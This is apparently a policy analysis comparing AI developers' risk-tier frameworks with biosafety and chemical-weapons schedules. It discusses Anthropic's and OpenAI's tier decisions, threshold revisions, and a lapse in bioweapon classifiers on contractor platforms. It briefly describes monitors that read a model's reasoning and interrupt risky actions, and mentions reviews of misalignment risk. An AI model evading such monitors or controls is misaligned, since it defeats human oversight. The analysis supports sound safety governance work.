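**A schedule-style test** assigns a model to a schedule by weighing its danger against its legitimate uses, then sets controls by quantity. The model has many ordinary uses, so it goes in the lowest schedule. Suppose that schedule requires a declaration above 10²⁵ operations and inspections above 10²⁶, and the middle schedule sets both thresholds ten times lower. The model falls between the lowest schedule's thresholds, so the developer has to declare it but can release it without an inspection.

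The same model therefore requires strong safeguards, a delay for review or a completed form, depending on the test. Changing one fact about the model at a time shows which facts affect each test's result.

| Change to the example | Biosafety-style | DURC-style | Schedule-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Level 3 | Independent review before release | Lowest schedule: declaration |
| Only trained staff in certified laboratories may use it | Level 2 | No special review, if experts now think a catastrophe highly unlikely | No change |
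| It has few ordinary uses, but anyone can still get it | No change | No change | Middle schedule: declaration and inspection |
| Better methods produce the same abilities with 5 × 10²⁴ operations | No change | No change | Lowest schedule: no declaration |

The last row is the most worrying because the model is just as dangerous, but its developer no longer has to do anything under the schedule-style test. The other two tests avoid that mistake but depend heavily on the trial and on the people who interpret it. If the assessors ignored the range around the estimate of 1.5, they might choose Level 2 and skip the independent review.

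## How have AI tiers handled errors and revision so far?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each had to place a model in a tier when test results were inconclusive. These decisions go back only to 2025, but Anthropic has already disclosed one large control failure and rewritten several of its thresholds.

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had not used before. It called the step precautionary, since it could no longer rule out that the model crossed its threshold for help with weapons but had not concluded that it did.

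Under the policy Anthropic had updated eight days earlier, a model could keep the weaker ASL-2 safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Uncertainty about a model's abilities was therefore a reason to apply stronger safeguards. If the policy had required proof of danger, Opus 4 would have remained at ASL-2 on the same evidence.

Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day as Opus 4, stayed under ASL-2. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) still listed it as the most capable model with only those protections. Nobody has shown whether Opus 4 needed the stricter tier, since the large laboratory trial of models from that period was inconclusive.

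### Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision over cyberattacks. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It had rated earlier models no higher than High for cybersecurity.

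OpenAI paused only the internal Astra activities that did not yet meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing. The monitors check the model's written reasoning and can trigger a security response that interrupts risky actions.

OpenAI's final classification of Astra was Critical, the same as its provisional one, and it released the model on September 3, 27 days after the warning. The company studied and settled the case promptly, but it also wrote the threshold and judged whether its own safeguards were adequate. The quick release could mean that the safeguards were nearly ready or that the standard for them was low.

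Anthropic's policy would not have placed Astra in any tier for its cyber abilities. GovAI noted that the February 2026 version removed references to cyber operations without explanation, perhaps because Anthropic thought such operations unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found the omission odd. Anthropic and OpenAI may be guarding against different amounts of harm. Anthropic's policy addresses existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, a higher bar than OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

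### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires AI progress to double in speed, probably because of automation. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR also read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in it.

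In the policy's example, a doubling means 81-fold growth in effective compute in a year, so a factor of 1.97 would mean about 76-fold growth (9 to the power of 1.97). Probably no one can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote in the private report that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

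In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation or see the unredacted findings.

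Anthropic's official position then changed within days, in the prospectus for its planned share sale. On November 2 the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. On November 9 it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The November 9 and 10 statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

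A good reason to accept forecasts is that benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had noticed one acceleration only in retrospect. If the speed of progress had already doubled by July 15, the November determination came almost four months late, even with a forecast.

However, outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much faster it expected progress to be. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material included forecasts for future models.

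It is also unclear what the determination requires Anthropic to do. Some duties, such as getting an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, depend on a particular model crossing the threshold, but Anthropic did not name a model. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

### Contractor traffic without the classifiers

From May 2025 to April 2026, the ASL-3 classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with Anthropic's models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on the August risk report.

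A software flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could spot the problem in the usual records. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many had no screening that could have stopped even the least sophisticated attackers Anthropic had planned for.

This was a control failure. Anthropic had put the models in ASL-3, which requires the classifiers, but did not apply them to one route into the models. A higher tier would probably not have helped, because the same flag could have switched off stronger classifiers. The 2007 escape at Pirbright was similar, since the virus got out through damaged drains and not because anyone had underestimated it. In both cases, the remedy is to fix the gap and look for others.

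Anthropic also made a mistake in its risk assessment. In February 2026, it rated the risk of its models helping to produce known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible", without considering the contractor platforms. It has since revised that rating to low, which corrected its estimate of the risk remaining after controls but did not change the models' tier.

To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

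- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.
- 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers.
- 62 came from neither, and staff read all of them.

Staff also read 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were possibly dual-use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

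The review is more reassuring about ordinary contractors than about an attacker posing as one. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors, and the attacker's questions would have looked like part of the job. By the rule of three, after finding nothing in 30 transcripts, up to about 10% of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, or nearly 40, could still be concerning. Staff would also have missed any misuse that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

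In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a second failure involving the same vendors. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One of those models was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable, which was exposed without the blocking classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it.

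Anthropic now thinks it more likely that similar gaps exist elsewhere. It published the failures partly so that other developers would check their own systems, but The Next Web found no comparable disclosure from a rival.

### Eight revisions in under three years

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons for most of the changes. The last column of the table is a judgement about the effect of the changes.

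| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | An AI that can replicate and adapt on its own triggers more testing, no longer stricter safeguards | Ability at the level first chosen would not need ASL-3 | Looser |
| October 2024 | New threshold for AI that significantly advances AI development | Progress could outpace testing | Stricter |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Thresholds do not fall into discrete levels | Looser |
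| March 2025 | New threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 | Stricter |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Attackers are more likely to trick a model than to steal it | Looser |
| February 2026 | No preset future levels or implied promise to pause, but regular risk reports and public safety goals | Competitors' behaviour matters, and fixed lists of controls are too rigid | Weaker commitments, more disclosure |
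| April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust may demand outside review | None given | Stricter |
| May 2026 | Novel-weapons threshold reworded from significant help to replacing scarce experts | The new wording matches the threat better | Looser |
| July 2026 | Steady progress does not meet the automated-research threshold, even if AI is sustaining it | The threshold is meant to capture runaway self-improvement | Looser |

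In 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint". It said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. This resembles NIH's strict start with recombinant DNA in 1976, but published experiments supported NIH's decision to relax its rules, while Anthropic's changelog gives only the company's changed opinion.

The 2025 remark about discrete levels is more persuasive, and it undermines the analogy with biosafety levels. A model may be close to a threshold for weapons but far from one for automated research, so no single level describes it well.

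### Correction or loosening?

Someone sympathetic to Anthropic could see these revisions as the company improving its rules as it learns, as a good regime should, while a critic could see it relaxing them as they begin to constrain it. Both readings have support, and which one fits better varies from one change to another.

The February 2026 revision is the hardest to describe as a correction. Anthropic changed how strict its controls would be because of what it had learned about governments and its competitors, while its view of how hazardous its models were stayed the same.

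GovAI's analysts at first disliked the revision, mainly because dropping the implied pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it, because they thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also reported Anthropic's argument that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit reaching a threshold, since doing so could require very costly safeguards or a pause. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse, and that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework".

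In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that the policy always allowed revision. GovAI points out that it also had an escape clause for cases where a competitor lacked equivalent safeguards, and that Anthropic broadened this clause in the second version. Both points are fair readings of the text, but they don't explain why employees described the commitment so much more firmly than it was written.

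Mowshowitz and GovAI disagree less than this suggests. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before breaking the old rule, and Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable. Both complain that Anthropic benefited from the trust its promises earned, and say it should now expect people to trust its new ones less.

The timing of some changes supports the critics:

- Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released the first model that had to meet it.
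- On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, though this was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later the new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one.
- Anthropic reworded the novel-weapons threshold in May 2026. By August it thought its models might significantly help the relevant attackers, which was close to the old wording, but that they did not meet the new one.

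The February determination also rested on little evidence. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the relevant tests that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

This pattern would appear if a company changed its thresholds to keep its models from crossing them. It would also appear if the company examined each threshold closely only when a model approached it, which is when vague wording starts to matter. We can't tell from the dates alone which happened. Anthropic could make the question easier to answer by rating its current models under both the old and new wording whenever it changes a threshold. It came close to doing this for novel weapons in its August report.

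The November 2026 determination is the best evidence against the critics. Anthropic announced that it had met its most serious threshold, based on a forecast it could have kept private. GovAI's account of the incentives suggests this was possible because, since February, reaching the threshold has no longer implied a pause, so Anthropic gives up much less by admitting it. The new policy may therefore lead to more honest classifications with weaker consequences.

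Most changes to the thresholds since 2025 seem better described as loosening, even where the new wording is more sensible. That description fits the protections already in use less well. GovAI found in March that Anthropic had lowered none of them, though The Next Web reported in August that Anthropic had loosened biology safeguards on one public model during the year.

### Who can change the rules

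Anthropic has revised its policy more often in three years than CDC and NIH have revised their biosafety handbook in four decades. The chemical schedules have changed only once. Revising quickly is useful when the leading model changes every few months, and Anthropic fixed some unclear wording within weeks. But Anthropic has promised only to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

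Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and its board must approve them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An AI developer can therefore change a threshold without anyone else's consent. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention also write the rules that bind them, but no member can change a schedule alone.

Outside review has started to fill part of this gap. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version of its February report after METR's review. However, Anthropic sets the terms. It had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it, though it did neither. By contrast, OPCW inspectors have a right of entry under a treaty. The Trust could have demanded an outside review of the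 August report, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not.

In the older regimes, chemical controls became tighter after an attack, and biosafety officials lowered the level for some pathogens after years of experience with them. Most of Anthropic's looser thresholds followed neither a crisis nor a published experiment. In August, the company did raise its risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low but not negligible" to low. It said its arguments probably still supported the earlier rating, but recent incidents had made it less certain.

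AI developers could borrow several safeguards on revision without copying the slow timetables:

- **Notice before loosening.** A developer could publish any change that raises a threshold or weakens a safeguard as a proposal and take comments first, as US agencies usually do with their rules. Thirty days would match the time Anthropic gives outside reviewers to comment on a risk report.
- **Immediate tightening.** When a test reveals a new danger, developers need to be free to act at once and take comments afterwards, as the US health department did with laboratory-made coronaviruses in 2021.
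- **Proposals from outside.** A developer could let its outside reviewers trigger a formal reconsideration of a threshold, with a published answer, much as any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can propose a change to the schedules.

The Convention's full procedure can take about a year, which would be too slow for AI models. Anthropic's most capable model changed from Opus 4.6 to the Mythos series between the company's February and August reports.

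In a voluntary scheme, companies may make fewer promises if those promises are hard to loosen later. Requiring a month's notice would discourage them only a little, since they could still make the change. Letting outsiders block a change would discourage them much more, and developers would probably accept it only if a law or an agreement bound their competitors too.
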